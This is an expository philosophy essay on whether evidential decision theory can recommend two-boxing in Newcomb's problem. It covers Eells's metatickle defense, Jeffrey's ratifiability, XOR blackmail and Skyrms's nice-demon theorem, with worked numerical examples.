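# The tickle defense and ratifiability: can evidential decision theory recommend taking both boxes?

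## Why would an evidentialist want to take both boxes?

The tickle defense and the argument from ratifiability both concern Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about whether to take one box or two. On evidential decision theory, you should choose the act with the highest expected value, weighting each state of the world by its probability given the act. Philosophers usually take the theory to recommend one box, but in the early 1980s Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey argued that it can recommend both. Jeffrey had developed the theory in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), Eells wanted to keep it, and both thought that taking two boxes was the right choice.

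### The problem and two ways to value an act

A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take the opaque box alone (act A1) or take both (A2). A predictor whose record you trust has already forecast your choice. If he forecast A1, he put the million in the opaque box, and if he forecast A2, he left it empty. The physicist William Newcomb devised the case, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Let M be the proposition that the million is in the opaque box.

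| | M: million in the opaque box | not-M: opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| A1: take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| A2: take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In either column, A2 yields $1,000 more than A1. A2 therefore *dominates* A1, meaning that it does better in every state of the world. But dominance reasoning can mislead when your act affects which state obtains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that he will either pass his exam or not, and that studying is wasted effort either way, so he should not study. He overlooks that studying raises his chance of passing. For this reason, Eells, in *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982), limits the dominance principle to cases where your act has no causal effect on which state obtains. The principle still applies to Newcomb's problem, because the predictor acts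 before you choose.

Evidential decision theory deals with the student in another way, without mentioning causes. It ranks acts by expected desirability, V:

V(A) = P(M | A) × D(A & M) + P(not-M | A) × D(A & not-M)

Here P(M | A) is the probability of M given that you perform A, and D is the desirability of an outcome, which can be read as dollars. Eells borrows an example from Jeffrey to show why such conditional probabilities are appealing. You are taking wine to a dinner and have forgotten whether your hosts plan chicken or beef. White wine is worth 10 with chicken and −10 with beef; red is worth 0 with chicken and 10 with beef. If the probability of chicken is 0.6 whatever you bring, red has the higher expected desirability, 4 to 2. If your hosts may instead adapt the meal to the wine, so that chicken has a probability of 0.9 given white and 0.3 given red, white is better, 8 to 7. The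 conditional probabilities reflect the hosts' response without a separate statement of what causes what.

In Newcomb's problem the same formula favors one box. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, sets P(M | A1) at 0.9 and P(M | A2) at 0.1:

V(A1) = 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

V(A2) = 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

The predictor could be much less accurate than this. One-boxing has the higher V whenever the gap between the two conditional probabilities exceeds 0.001, as Jeffrey points out in his chapter *Decision*. A predictor who is right 50.1 percent of the time would be enough.

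Causal decision theory ranks acts by a different quantity, causal expected utility or U. It weights states that you cannot influence by their unconditional probability:

U(A) = P(M) × D(A & M) + P(not-M) × D(A & not-M)

If p is P(M), then U(A1) is $1,000,000p, and U(A2) is $1,001,000p + $1,000(1 − p), which simplifies to $1,000,000p + $1,000. Taking both boxes is therefore worth $1,000 more, whatever the value of p.

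U is causal because it is restricted to states that you cannot influence, and the formula goes wrong without that restriction. Suppose you divide the possibilities into "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong", and give a right prediction a probability of 0.9 regardless of your act. The formula for U then gives $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for both. But you do influence whether the prediction is right, since the forecast is already in place and your choice will either match it or not. To use U, you therefore have to know which states you cannot influence before you calculate. V doesn't require this, because it gives the same figure however you divide up the states. James M. Joyce lists this property among the distinctive features of Jeffrey's theory in the biographical entry *Jeffrey, Richard Carl*.

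### The gene for smoking

People may distrust their intuitions about a predictor like this one. A more ordinary case comes from the statistician R. A. Fisher, who in 1959 urged scientists to take seriously the idea that smoking and lung cancer have a *common cause*: a factor that produces both and so correlates them, although neither causes the other. Fisher's candidate was a gene. In the philosophers' version, which Stern calls Big Tobacco's Dream, the gene explains the whole correlation. It gives people the wish to smoke, it also gives them cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. (In fact smoking does cause cancer. The example asks what you should do if you believed otherwise.)

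Jeffrey gives a numerical example of this in *Decision*. A smoker who accepts the hypothesis is deciding whether to quit, and thinks there is a 0.3 probability that she has the bad form of the gene. Smokers with the bad form continue with probability 0.9 and get cancer with probability 0.2. For those with the good form, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.01. Within each group, continuing and cancer are independent. If continuing is worth 100 without cancer and 1 with it, and quitting is worth 95 without cancer and 0 with it, the example reproduces the margins that Jeffrey reports.

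| What she knows | Cancer risk if she continues | Cancer risk if she quits | V of continuing | V of quitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about her gene | 0.093 | 0.025 | 90.82 | 92.63 |
| She has the bad form | 0.20 | 0.20 | 80.20 | 76.00 |
| She has the good form | 0.01 | 0.01 | 99.01 | 94.05 |

By the evidential rule, then, she should quit while she doesn't know which form of the gene she has, but continue once she knows, whichever form it is. This reversal is possible because V is an average over the two forms, with weights that depend on the act. The probability of the bad form is 0.3 unconditionally, about 0.44 given that she continues, and about 0.08 given that she quits. Quitting has the higher V because it is evidence that she lacks the bad form. Causal expected utility uses a weight of 0.3 for both acts and is about 4.7 higher for continuing.

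The two lower rows also illustrate *screening off*. T screens off S from A if, once you know T, learning A does not change the probability of S. Here the gene screens off cancer from smoking because P(cancer | smoking & gene) equals P(cancer | gene), so a doctor who already knew that a patient had the gene would learn nothing more about her cancer risk from finding out that she smokes.

Most people who think the case through believe the advice to quit is wrong. Quitting would deprive the smoker of something she enjoys and leave her genes, and therefore her risk, unchanged. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's terms, quitting is auspicious but not efficacious. Eells wrote that "almost everyone" would agree with the verdict that corresponds to two-boxing in such down-to-earth cases. Jeffrey thought that a smoker who believed Fisher's story would be foolish to quit, although by the time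 he wrote *Decision* he had come to doubt that the smoker faces a genuine decision.

### Evidentialists who take one box and evidentialists who want two

Newcomb's problem has the same causal structure if the predictor relies on some feature of the agent that also causes her choice. In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells imagines a predictor who uses a brain scan and forecasts one-boxing if and only if the scan finds a certain neural property, which one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack. Someone who would keep smoking in Fisher's world then needs a reason not to take both boxes here.

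Some evidentialists see no need to take both boxes. Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, summed up their attitude as "Just one box for me, thank you." In their best-known argument, they ask two-boxers, "If you're so rational, why aren't you rich?" Over many rounds, one-boxers collect about a million dollars per round and two-boxers about a thousand. Arif Ahmed, a leading defender of evidential decision theory, has called this "a strong argument for one-boxing in the standard Newcomb case" (quoted in Wells).

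Wells thinks the argument fails, and his reply does more than restate the causal position. Suppose an observer put $1 million in the opaque box yesterday if he judged that you have blue eyes, and left it empty otherwise. Suppose also that blue-eyed people take one box and everyone else takes both. The one-boxers again get rich, but nobody would credit their wealth to good decisions, because they got the million for their eye color and each passed up $1,000. Wells argues that the neural property in Newcomb's problem has the same role as blue eyes in this example.

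In the eye-color case, an evidentialist knows the color of her eyes, so taking one box gives her no evidence about the million, and V favors taking both. The two cases differ for her only because she knows one fact about herself and not the other. Wells sharpens the point by letting the agent look inside the opaque box before choosing. If an evidentialist sees the million, she will take both boxes because $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000, and if she sees an empty box, she will take both for the $1,000. Yet with a predictor who is 90 percent reliable, she would pay up to $799,000 beforehand to avoid looking, which is the difference between the $900,000 she expects if she doesn't look and the $101,000 she expects if she does. An evidentialist can accept this and still take one box, but it is uncomfortable to choose an act that she knows she would reject after looking in the box, whatever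 she saw.

Eells and Jeffrey did not want to defend taking only one box. They could have switched to U, as many philosophers did, but Jeffrey was reluctant. According to Joyce, Jeffrey thought one of his theory's chief strengths was that it made no use of causation. Part of the appeal was simplicity. The wine example needs only probabilities and desirabilities, and Jeffrey preferred not to add a concept that philosophers had never managed to define to general satisfaction. Bertrand Russell was also suspicious of causation. Schwarz's lecture notes, *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, quote him as wanting the "complete extrusion" of the word "cause" from philosophy.

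Jeffrey also had a more constructive reason. He hoped to explain causal talk in terms of probability, in the tradition of David Hume. In *Probability Kinematics and Causality* he said he had long wanted to know what in your probabilities shows that you regard the truth of one proposition as promoting the truth of another. A theory of choice that took causes for granted would have assumed what he hoped to explain.

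The theory may not be purely evidential in practice. Skyrms (1990) observes in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* that you still need causal judgment to pick out which propositions are your acts, the ones you can make true if you please. But knowing what you can do requires much less than a full account of what your doing it would bring about, and Jeffrey hoped to reach the two-box answer with only the smaller requirement.

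### A twinge in the finger

The eye-color case suggests how an evidentialist could favor taking both boxes, because the agent already knows, before she chooses, everything her choice could have revealed about the million. A *tickle* would put her in the same position in Newcomb's problem. A tickle is a noticeable inner sign, such as an urge or a twinge, that reveals the common cause before she acts.

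Huttegger describes the simplest version. Suppose you feel a tickle in your left little finger when the predictor has put the million in the box, and feel nothing when he has not. If you feel the tickle, M is certain whichever act you consider, so V is $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,001,000 for taking both. If you don't, the figures are $0 and $1,000. In either case, you maximize V by taking both boxes.

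The tickle need not be perfectly reliable. Suppose the predictor scans people for the twinge and reads it correctly nine times in ten, nearly everyone with the twinge takes one box and nearly everyone without it takes both, and the scanner's errors are unrelated to what anyone chooses. An onlooker who cannot feel your twinge will find roughly the old correlation, with a probability for M of about 0.9 if you take one box and 0.1 if you take both. But you can feel whether you have the twinge. If you do, your probability for M is 0.9 on either act, and V is $900,000 for one box and $901,000 for both. If you don't, your probability is 0.1, and the figures are $100,000 and $101,000. The twinge screens off the million from your choice, so taking both boxes is better by $1,000 in either case. A craving could likewise screen off the gene from the smoker's choice. If the gene works by producing the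 craving, then noticing the craving already gives her the bad news, and smoking is no further evidence that she has the gene.

An agent facing the two boxes has little reason to expect a tickle, so the defense needs something that every reflective agent can be sure of having. Eells proposed the agent's knowledge of her own beliefs and desires. Jeffrey asked her to judge each act on the supposition that she had finally decided on it.

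## Does knowing your own beliefs and desires make your choice uninformative?

Whatever the predictor detects about you beforehand must somehow influence what you choose. In *Rational Decision and Causality*, Eells argued that if you are rational, it can do so only through your beliefs and desires. Knowing your beliefs and desires would then serve as a tickle. This is called the *metatickle* defense, where a metatickle is a proposition that fully describes your own beliefs and desires.

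### From the metatickle to two boxes

Let C be the common cause, perhaps a neural trait that the predictor scans for, and let T be the metatickle. The argument has four premises:

1. The common cause moves a rational agent to act only by giving her certain beliefs and desires.
2. She believes that it works in this way.
3. She knows what her beliefs and desires are, so P(T) = 1.
4. Her act is evidence about the state only because it is evidence about the common cause.

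Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, writes out the derivation. Once the agent's beliefs and desires are given, the presence of the common cause makes no further difference to what she does:

P(A | T & C) = P(A | T & not-C)

She is certain of T, so she can drop it, which leaves P(A | C) = P(A | not-C). Independence runs in both directions. If the cause gives no information about the act, the act gives none about the cause, and P(C | A) = P(C). Khan goes straight from here to the state, but that step needs the fourth premise. With it, we can write

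P(M | A) = P(M | C) × P(C | A) + P(M | not-C) × P(not-C | A)

Replacing P(C | A) with P(C) turns the right-hand side into P(M). The million is then equally probable whichever act you choose, so V equals U and taking both boxes is better by $1,000.

Suppose that 500 of 1,000 people have the trait, and the predictor fills the box for those 500 only. Of the people with the trait, 450 have beliefs and desires that favor taking one box, compared with 50 of the people without it. With or without the trait, 98 percent of people do what their beliefs and desires favor.

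| Attitudes and trait | Take one box | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Favor one box, trait present (box full) | 441 | 9 |
| Favor one box, trait absent (box empty) | 49 | 1 |
| Favor both boxes, trait present (box full) | 1 | 49 |
| Favor both boxes, trait absent (box empty) | 9 | 441 |

An onlooker finds the million in 442 of the 500 cases where someone takes one box, and in 58 of the 500 where someone takes both. A woman who knows that her own attitudes favor one box can ignore the lower half of the table. Her probability for the million is 0.9 whether she takes one box (441/490) or both (9/10). If she knows her attitudes favor both boxes, the probability is 0.1 either way. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) notes that Eells distinguished in 1981 between beliefs about a randomly selected participant and beliefs about the particular person who is deciding. Only beliefs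 about the person deciding belong in the calculation of V.

The example only works if some people, here 2 percent, act against their attitudes. If attitudes fixed the act completely, nobody in the top half of the table would take both boxes, so the probability of the million given that act would be undefined there.

### Agents who don't know their own minds

In a 1981 passage that Huttegger quotes, David Lewis, a founder of causal decision theory, agreed that a fully rational agent could not face a Newcomb problem, provided that full rationality includes self-knowledge. But partly rational people also have to choose, and Lewis thought that decision theory should cover them too. Something besides her beliefs and desires might influence such a person, contrary to the first premise. Or she might be unable to tell how strong her beliefs and desires are until she acts, contrary to the third.

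Even slight self-doubt can undermine the tickle defense. Suppose the woman in the example is only 99 percent sure that her attitudes favor one box. Taking both boxes would be so unusual for someone with those attitudes that it would give her reason to think she had misjudged herself. Her probability for the million is about 0.90 if she takes one box and 0.64 if she takes both, so V favors one box by about $264,000.

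Jackson and Pargetter soon added their own criticism in *Where the Tickle Defence Goes Wrong* (1983). When the paper was reprinted in 1985, Jackson added a postscript on the metatickle version, and Eells replied in the same volume. Eells had already acknowledged weaknesses in three kinds of metatickle defense in a paper for the Philosophy of Science Association's 1984 meeting, though he thought one was stronger than the other two. He denied that these weaknesses gave causal decision theory an advantage, and used an example to argue that causal decision theory needs a metatickle defense too.

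Huttegger also thinks Lewis's complaint applies to both sides. To use U, you have to identify and weigh all the relevant causal relationships, which may be too hard for an agent who is not ideally rational. He argues that to learn which theory is the better guide, we should compare the best version of each, and that whether real people can follow them is a separate question. He adds, following the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, that access to your own beliefs need not be conscious or articulate.

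In Newcomb's problem itself, though, U is $1,000 higher for taking both boxes than for taking one, whatever the probability of the million, so a causal decision theorist needs to know only that she can't affect the prediction. An evidentialist needs nearly perfect knowledge of her own mind to reach the same answer. Huttegger's reply is a good reason to think the theories can agree for an ideal agent, but Lewis was asking about agents who aren't ideal, and for them V may still be higher for taking one box.

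### A predictor who knows more than you do

Perfect knowledge of your beliefs and desires may not be enough either. The predictor might know something about how you make decisions that you don't, which would make the first premise false. Suppose that, among people whose attitudes favor one box, 98 percent of those with the trait take one box, compared with 97 percent of those without it. A participant who knew her attitudes perfectly would then have a probability of about 0.90 of getting the million if she took one box and 0.86 if she took both. V would be about $43,000 higher for taking one box. The trait has very little influence beyond what she knows about herself, but the gap between the two probabilities is still well above the 0.001 threshold.

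Huttegger accepts that the defense can fail in such cases, and he sees nothing obviously irrational in believing you are in one. He explains what is wrong with the agent's position in terms of *integrity*. An agent acts with integrity if her choice depends only on her credences, her utilities, and a decision rule she regards as correct. Someone who thinks hidden factors also influence her choice has to look at herself partly as an observer would. Huttegger limits his reconciliation of the two theories to agents with integrity, which he considers the most natural setting for decision theory.

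A predictor could also base its prediction on the agent's decision rule. Two people with the same beliefs and desires may choose differently if one maximizes V and the other maximizes U. Eells considered this possibility and rejected it. He held that a common cause can affect a rational person's probabilities and desirabilities, but not her choice of rule. His reason, which Khan quotes, is that the agent will expect the influence of whatever made her rational, such as her training and genetic make-up, to be "overwhelming".

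Neal, a statistician at the University of Toronto, objects that this assumes everyone involved is perfectly rational and has made no mistake about which decision theory is correct. Careful people still disagree about Newcomb's problem after 57 years of debate, so many of them must have made such a mistake, whichever side is right. And if everyone were perfectly rational, they would all make the same choice and the predictor's task would be trivial.

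Neal changes the smoking story to show that a common cause could influence people's choices through their decision rule. Everyone now wants to smoke, and everyone knows that smoking is correlated with cancer but doesn't cause it. Smokers and non-smokers show no difference in beliefs or desires when interviewed. The remaining explanation is that a lesion causes cancer and also inclines people toward a decision rule, such as maximizing U, that recommends smoking.

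Huttegger's condition doesn't exclude this case, because a smoker in Neal's story acts on her beliefs, her desires and a rule she considers correct, and so has integrity. An evidentialist could respond by adding the rule to the metatickle. A smoker who already knows which rule she will follow has the evidence before she acts. But a smoker who is still undecided between V and U will discover her rule only by deciding, and until then either choice would be evidence about the lesion.

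### Can a participant have a tickle at all?

Neal goes further and defines Newcomb's problem so that tickles cannot arise in it. In a valid case, nothing a participant knows may rationally change her probability that the prediction is correct, given her act. This includes private facts, such as having a headache, and facts about her deliberation, such as an initial inclination to take one box. A participant with a tickle that screened off the million from her choice would not be in a Newcomb problem. Neal reports that Ahmed takes the same view of smokers who can sense a tickle.

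A definition doesn't settle whether anyone could be in such a situation, so Neal describes how someone could stage one with present-day means. The predictor sorts people into categories, using facts such as birthplace, height, brain volume and whether they have taken a philosophy course. To learn how often people in each category take one box, he puts a sample of people through a fake version of the game. In one of Neal's examples, the larger category contains 80 percent of people, of whom 5 percent take one box, and the smaller contains the other 20 percent, of whom 55 percent do. If the predictor always forecasts one-boxing for the smaller category, and forecasts it with probability 0.139 for the larger, he will predict correctly for 77 percent of one-boxers and 77 percent of two-boxers.

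The participant's ignorance makes this a valid case. If she knew her category and how the predictor treated it, she would learn nothing more about the box from her choice. But she may not know her category, especially if it depends on something like brain volume or a gene variant. Her choice is then evidence about her category, and the million has a probability of 0.77 if she takes one box and 0.23 if she takes both. V is $770,000 for one box and $231,000 for both. Neal finds that the condition can also hold if she knows her category but has no idea which choice is more common in it. Knowing more about herself need not change this, as long as she has no reason to connect what she knows with one choice rather than the other.

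Eells's metatickle doesn't help her here. Neal stipulates that all participants want money and believe the same things about the setup, so she can't learn her category from her beliefs and desires on these matters. Neal says people choose differently because they use different decision rules or apply them more or less well.

A felt inclination might still make the choice uninformative. Neal's worked examples treat private facts as independent of the predictor's categories, which is reasonable for a headache. But if belonging to a category affects people's choices by giving them an inclination, the inclination is evidence about the category. Suppose the figures of 5 and 55 percent are the shares of people who *feel drawn* to one box, and people occasionally go against this feeling for unrelated reasons. Someone who feels drawn to one box then has a probability of 0.77 for the million whichever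 act she chooses, and V favors both boxes by $1,000. Neal acknowledges that private knowledge, including knowledge of how one's deliberation is going, is the biggest threat to his condition. He still recommends both boxes in these scenarios, but for causal reasons that don't require a tickle.

### The termite letter

The fourth premise is that the act is evidence about the state only by way of a common cause. This premise fails in XOR blackmail, a case discussed in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017). You have heard a rumor that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. A predictor known for his honesty finds out whether the rumor is true and forecasts what you would do if he wrote to you asking for $1,000. He sends the letter if and only if either you have no termites and will pay, or you have termites and won't pay. He explains all this in the letter,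 which you have received. Should you pay?

If the predictor is infallible, V is −$1,000 for paying and −$1,000,000 for refusing, so an evidentialist pays, although paying has no effect on whether there are termites. Nothing causes both the payment and the absence of termites. They are correlated because the predictor chooses who gets a letter, and among those people, the ones who pay have no termites and the ones who refuse do. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that an evidentialist would pay even with perfect self-knowledge.

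They assume an infallible predictor for simplicity and call substituting a fallible one a "trivial exercise." But the substitution can change the effect of self-knowledge. Suppose that the rumor has a 50 percent chance of being true, and that half of all people have attitudes that favor paying and half have attitudes that favor refusing. People follow their attitudes 95 percent of the time. The predictor reads those attitudes correctly 95 percent of the time, and his errors are independent of whether people follow their attitudes. His forecasts are then right 90.5 percent of the time.

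| What the recipient knows | Chance of termites if she pays | Chance of termites if she refuses | V of paying | V of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about her attitudes | 0.095 | 0.905 | −$96,000 | −$905,000 |
| Her attitudes favor paying | 0.05 | 0.05 | −$51,000 | −$50,000 |
| Her attitudes favor refusing | 0.95 | 0.95 | −$951,000 | −$950,000 |

The predictor based his forecast on the recipient's attitudes. If she knows them, she learns nothing more about the forecast from her act, so she should refuse, whatever those attitudes are.

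Self-knowledge doesn't make her choice uninformative if the predictor is just as accurate given everything she knows about herself, as in Neal's definition. If he is 90 percent accurate in that sense, and the rumor again has even odds, V is $799,000 higher for paying. An infallible predictor is the limiting case, and he would defeat the tickle defense in Newcomb's problem too, since one-boxers would always find the million and two-boxers never would. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a tickle defense can lead an evidentialist to take two boxes, but their predictor is right 99 percent of the time in Newcomb's problem and never wrong in the blackmail problem. The letter is a real example of evidence without a common cause, but self-knowledge is useless in their version because the predictor is infallible.

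### Why the defense works better for smokers

The defense is more convincing when the common cause works through something the agent can notice, such as a craving for cigarettes. Ahmed relies on this in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014). He agrees that someone who believes a lesion causes both smoking and cancer should smoke, and he argues that the lesion must act on her desires. Neal quotes him as saying that the lesion has to promote smoking even among people who don't know that smoking is evidence of it. For those people, maximizing V and maximizing U lead to the same choice, so a difference in decision rule couldn't explain why some of them smoke. Newcomb's problem has no equivalent group, because every participant knows about the predictor.

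Ahmed rejects the same defense in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each of two people can take $1,000, but doing so denies the other $1,000,000. Suppose Alice thinks she and her partner deliberate by the same mechanism. She may know her beliefs, desires and inclinations, but according to Ahmed she can find out what they lead to only by deciding, so her choice is still evidence about her partner's. If the same is true of the predictor's evidence in Newcomb's problem, an evidentialist can smoke and still take one box.

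Neal finds it odd that Ahmed allows a common cause to affect how people deliberate in Alice's dilemma but calls the idea absurd in the smoking case. The two positions seem compatible, because a lesion that explains ordinary smoking has to affect people who never think about what their smoking indicates, while Alice's mechanism has to explain only choices in her dilemma. Neal avoids Ahmed's argument by imagining that everyone knows the facts about the lesion, and he concedes that his story is "rather implausible".

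How precisely an agent must know her own beliefs and desires also depends on the stakes. With the desirabilities given for Jeffrey's smoker, V favors continuing to smoke unless that raises her probability of cancer by more than about four percentage points, so a rough awareness of her craving may be enough. In Newcomb's problem, a remaining difference of just over a tenth of a percentage point is enough for V to favor taking one box. But the smoker's wider margin depends on the values assigned. Yudkowsky and Soares value smoking at $1,000 and avoiding a fatal cancer at $1,000,000, so their smoker would need to know herself as precisely as someone choosing between the boxes.

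Yudkowsky and Soares report Eells's objection that the smoking problem is contrived because it requires people to choose while uncertain of their own desires. Most smokers know that they want to smoke. A participant in Newcomb's problem knows that she wants the money, but so does every other player, so she can't infer from this what the predictor found.

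## Does choosing only what you would ratify lead to two boxes?

Jeffrey's proposal requires less self-knowledge than Eells's metatickle, because you don't have to know what you believe and want now. You suppose that you have finally decided on an act, and ask whether you would then still prefer it to the alternatives. Jeffrey proposed this in "The Logic of Decision Defended" (1981), and the 1983 edition of *The Logic of Decision* has a section titled "Ratifiability". Sobel quotes his "romantic" version of the rule: "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen." Huttegger quotes a passage in which Jeffrey gives his reason, which is that you act on the credences and desirabilities you have at the end of deliberation, not the ones you started with.

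### Deciding and then doing

Jeffrey treats the decision and the act as separate events. D1 is a final decision to take one box, and D2 is a final decision to take both. D1 nearly always leads to A1, but there is a small chance of a *slip*, in which you decide on one act and perform another. An act is *ratifiable* if it is at least as good as every alternative on the supposition that you have finally decided on it. The formula for V gives these values when P(M | A & D) replaces P(M | A). *Ratificationism* is the doctrine that the acts worth choosing are the ratifiable ones.

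Suppose the predictor is right about nine decisions in ten, and any slip between your decision and your act is independent of his forecast. Your decision then screens off the million from the act. If you decide to take one box (D1), the probability of the million is 0.9 whatever you go on to do, so V is $900,000 for taking one box and $901,000 for taking both. You would then prefer to take both, so one-boxing is not ratifiable. If you decide to take both (D2), the probability is 0.1, and V is $100,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both. You would still prefer to take both, so two-boxing is ratifiable.

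Jeffrey's ratifiability test changes evidential decision theory, whereas Eells had defended the theory as it stood. The test can favor taking both boxes even when V is higher for taking one. For example, if you think you are equally likely to decide either way, and expect to act against your decision 1 percent of the time, V is $892,000 for one box and $109,000 for both, yet only two-boxing is ratifiable. Sobel calls the proposal a conservative revision. It treats decisions as distinct from acts and prior to them, but it doesn't mention causes. According to Sobel, Eells suggested that Jeffrey may have wanted a theory that less sophisticated agents could also use.

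Like the metatickle defense, the test works only for people who don't always carry out their decisions. If you were certain to carry out every decision, V for taking both boxes given D1 would be undefined.

### When a slip is evidence

Jeffrey also applied the test to the prisoner's dilemma. Two prisoners must each confess or stay silent. Confessing is worth −4 if the other prisoner confesses and 0 if he doesn't, while silence is worth −10 and −1 respectively. If each prisoner regards his own choice as strong evidence of the other's, silence has the higher V, nearly −1 against nearly −4. But suppose that once a prisoner has decided, he gets no further evidence about his partner from what he then does. Given a decision to confess, confessing is worth about −4 and silence about −10. Given a decision to stay silent, confessing is worth about 0 and silence about −1. Only confessing is therefore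 ratifiable, and Jeffrey thought it was the right choice.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen suggested a variant in which the test gives the opposite answer. Anything that stopped one prisoner from confessing after he had decided to would probably stop the other too. A prisoner who decides to confess but stays silent has reason to think that his partner is also silent. So if he has decided to confess, silence is worth about −1 and confessing about −4. If slips from silence to confession are also correlated, silence is the only ratifiable act.

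Jeffrey still thought the prisoner should confess, so he concluded that the test had failed. According to Sobel, Jeffrey changed his mind between 1981 and 1983. On an early page of the 1983 edition, Jeffrey wrote that ratifiability gives the right solution in many but, "alas!", not all of the troublesome cases. Sobel believes Jeffrey inserted this at the last minute.

The same thing can happen in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor foresees slips as well as decisions, so that the million is there with probability 0.9 if you take one box and 0.1 if you take both, whatever you decided. V is then $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for both, given either decision, so only one-boxing is ratifiable.

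Sobel doubts that slips like these are plausible in the prisoners' case. The prisoners are nearly certain to do what they decide, and a change of mind doesn't count as a slip, because the test supposes a final decision. That leaves events such as a stroke or a secret dose of sodium pentothal, and a prisoner has little reason to think that these would happen to both men or neither. The payoffs make the variant even harder to defend. If a prisoner who decides to confess is practically certain that his partner will confess when he does, silence looks better only if his partner would also slip into silence in more than two-thirds of the cases where he does.

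Newcomb's problem is much more sensitive. Suppose the predictor foresees a fraction *s* of slips, and in those cases forecasts the act with his usual 90 percent accuracy. Given D2, V is still $101,000 for taking both boxes, but it is $100,000 + $800,000*s* for taking one. If he foresees more than one slip in 800, one-boxing becomes ratifiable and two-boxing no longer is. A predictor who works from a brain scan might plausibly notice one oncoming tremor in 800.

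Sobel thinks that van Fraassen's variant counts against ratificationism however far-fetched it is, because the case is possible and the test gives the wrong answer in it. He considers his own counterexample, about a cinema-goer who wants popcorn, more natural. Joyce has argued that Jeffrey's worries about ratificationism were not compelling. He objects instead that a valid ratificationist argument already presupposes causal decision theory.

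### A definition that needs causal states

The complaint is easiest to see in the definition that Skyrms gives, which does without slips. He starts with a set of states, K1, K2 and so on, that the agent can't influence and that determine the payoff together with her act. The causal expected utility of an act A, conditional on a proposition X, is

U(A | X) = P(K1 | X) × V(A & K1) + P(K2 | X) × V(A & K2) + …

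An act Ai is ratifiable if and only if, for every alternative Aj,

U(Ai | Ai) ≥ U(Aj | Ai)

The agent supposes that she performs Ai, revises her probabilities for the states, and compares all the acts using those revised probabilities. U(Ai | Ai) equals V(Ai), so V gives the correct value for the act under test but not for the other acts.

In Newcomb's problem, if the agent supposes A1, the probability of the million is 0.9, so the expected payoff is $900,000 for taking one box and $901,000 for taking both. If the agent supposes A2, the probability is 0.1, and the expected payoffs are $100,000 and $101,000. These are the same figures as before, but the agent no longer has to imagine deciding on one act and performing another, so it makes no difference whether the predictor foresees slips. Two-boxing is the only ratifiable act, because taking both boxes has the higher expected payoff under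 either supposition.

But the answer depends on choosing the right states. If the states are "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong", the test gives the wrong answer, just as U does, and only one-boxing passes. To rule out these states, you have to know what your choice influences, and Jeffrey had hoped to avoid relying on that kind of knowledge.

Skyrms accepts the consequence, saying that once you have identified the right states, the simplest way to find the act worth choosing is to maximize U. He thinks ratifiability matters more for the questions it raises, especially in game theory. In 1987 the economist Robert Aumann used the same notion without singling it out. He showed that when players have common knowledge of one another's rationality, each expects to choose an act she would have no reason to abandon if told privately that she was going to choose it.

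Jeffrey's original version does not mention causal states, so it is less obviously open to the charge. It does need the premise that the decision screens off the million from the act, but that is a claim about probabilities, which an agent could believe without having any view about causes. In van Fraassen's variant, where the premise is false, both of Jeffrey's criteria, V and ratifiability, favor silence, yet he held that the prisoner should confess. His judgment makes sense if he was relying on the fact that one prisoner's silence does not cause the other's.

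Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, credits Jeffrey with recognizing that a rational agent evaluates each act on the supposition that she performs it. In Joyce's view, causal decision theory does this too, but with a different kind of supposition. An evidentialist asks what she would believe if she learned that she was taking one box, while a causal decision theorist asks what would be the case if she took one box. Joyce maintains that beliefs about what an act would cause can't be reduced to conditional probabilities among propositions with no causal content, but he doesn't argue for this in the paper.

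### The nice demon

Even with the causal states in place, it is not obvious how much agreement ratifiability can bring about. Skyrms does prove that the act you end up choosing will have maximal U when you choose it, provided that it remains ratifiable as you approach the moment of choice and that your probabilities for the states given each act change continuously. Once you are certain that you will perform an act, supposing that you perform it changes nothing, so U(A | Ai) is the same as U(A).

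A more ambitious form of ratificationism holds that V and U themselves agree at the moment of action. Taken literally, this has no clear meaning, because the rejected act then has probability zero, so its V is undefined. Skyrms therefore asks what V approaches as the agent becomes certain of her choice. He uses an example to show that no coherent, continuous way of deliberating can make V and U agree in this limit from every starting point.

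A nice demon has predicted whether you will choose act 1 or act 2, and has arranged things so that you are rewarded if he is right. Act 1 pays 1 in state 1, act 2 pays 2 in state 2, and a mismatch pays nothing. You are sure the demon is right. You start with a probability of 0.9 for act 1 with state 1, and 0.1 for act 2 with state 2.

Coherence requires the probability of a mismatch to stay at zero. While it is zero, you consider a bet that pays $1 if there is a mismatch worthless, so you would give it to a bettor for nothing. If the probability later rose, she could sell the bet back to you, and you would lose money whatever happened. So throughout your deliberation, state 1 is certain given act 1, and state 2 is certain given act 2. V therefore stays at 1 for act 1 and 2 for act 2, and these are also its limiting values. But when you settle on an act, you become certain of the matching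 state, and U depends on which state that is.

| | Limit of V | U if you settle on act 1 | U if you settle on act 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Act 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Neither column for U matches the column for V, which proves the theorem, but the two theories recommend different acts only if you settle on act 1. If you settle on act 2, both rank act 2 first, though the numbers differ. Someone who maximizes U might well settle on act 1, because at the start U is 0.9 for act 1 and 0.2 for act 2, while someone who maximizes V would prefer act 2 all along. Skyrms also concedes in a note that the proof may not be decisive, since a defender could argue that the kind of rational agent the defender has in mind shouldn't start with such probabilities.

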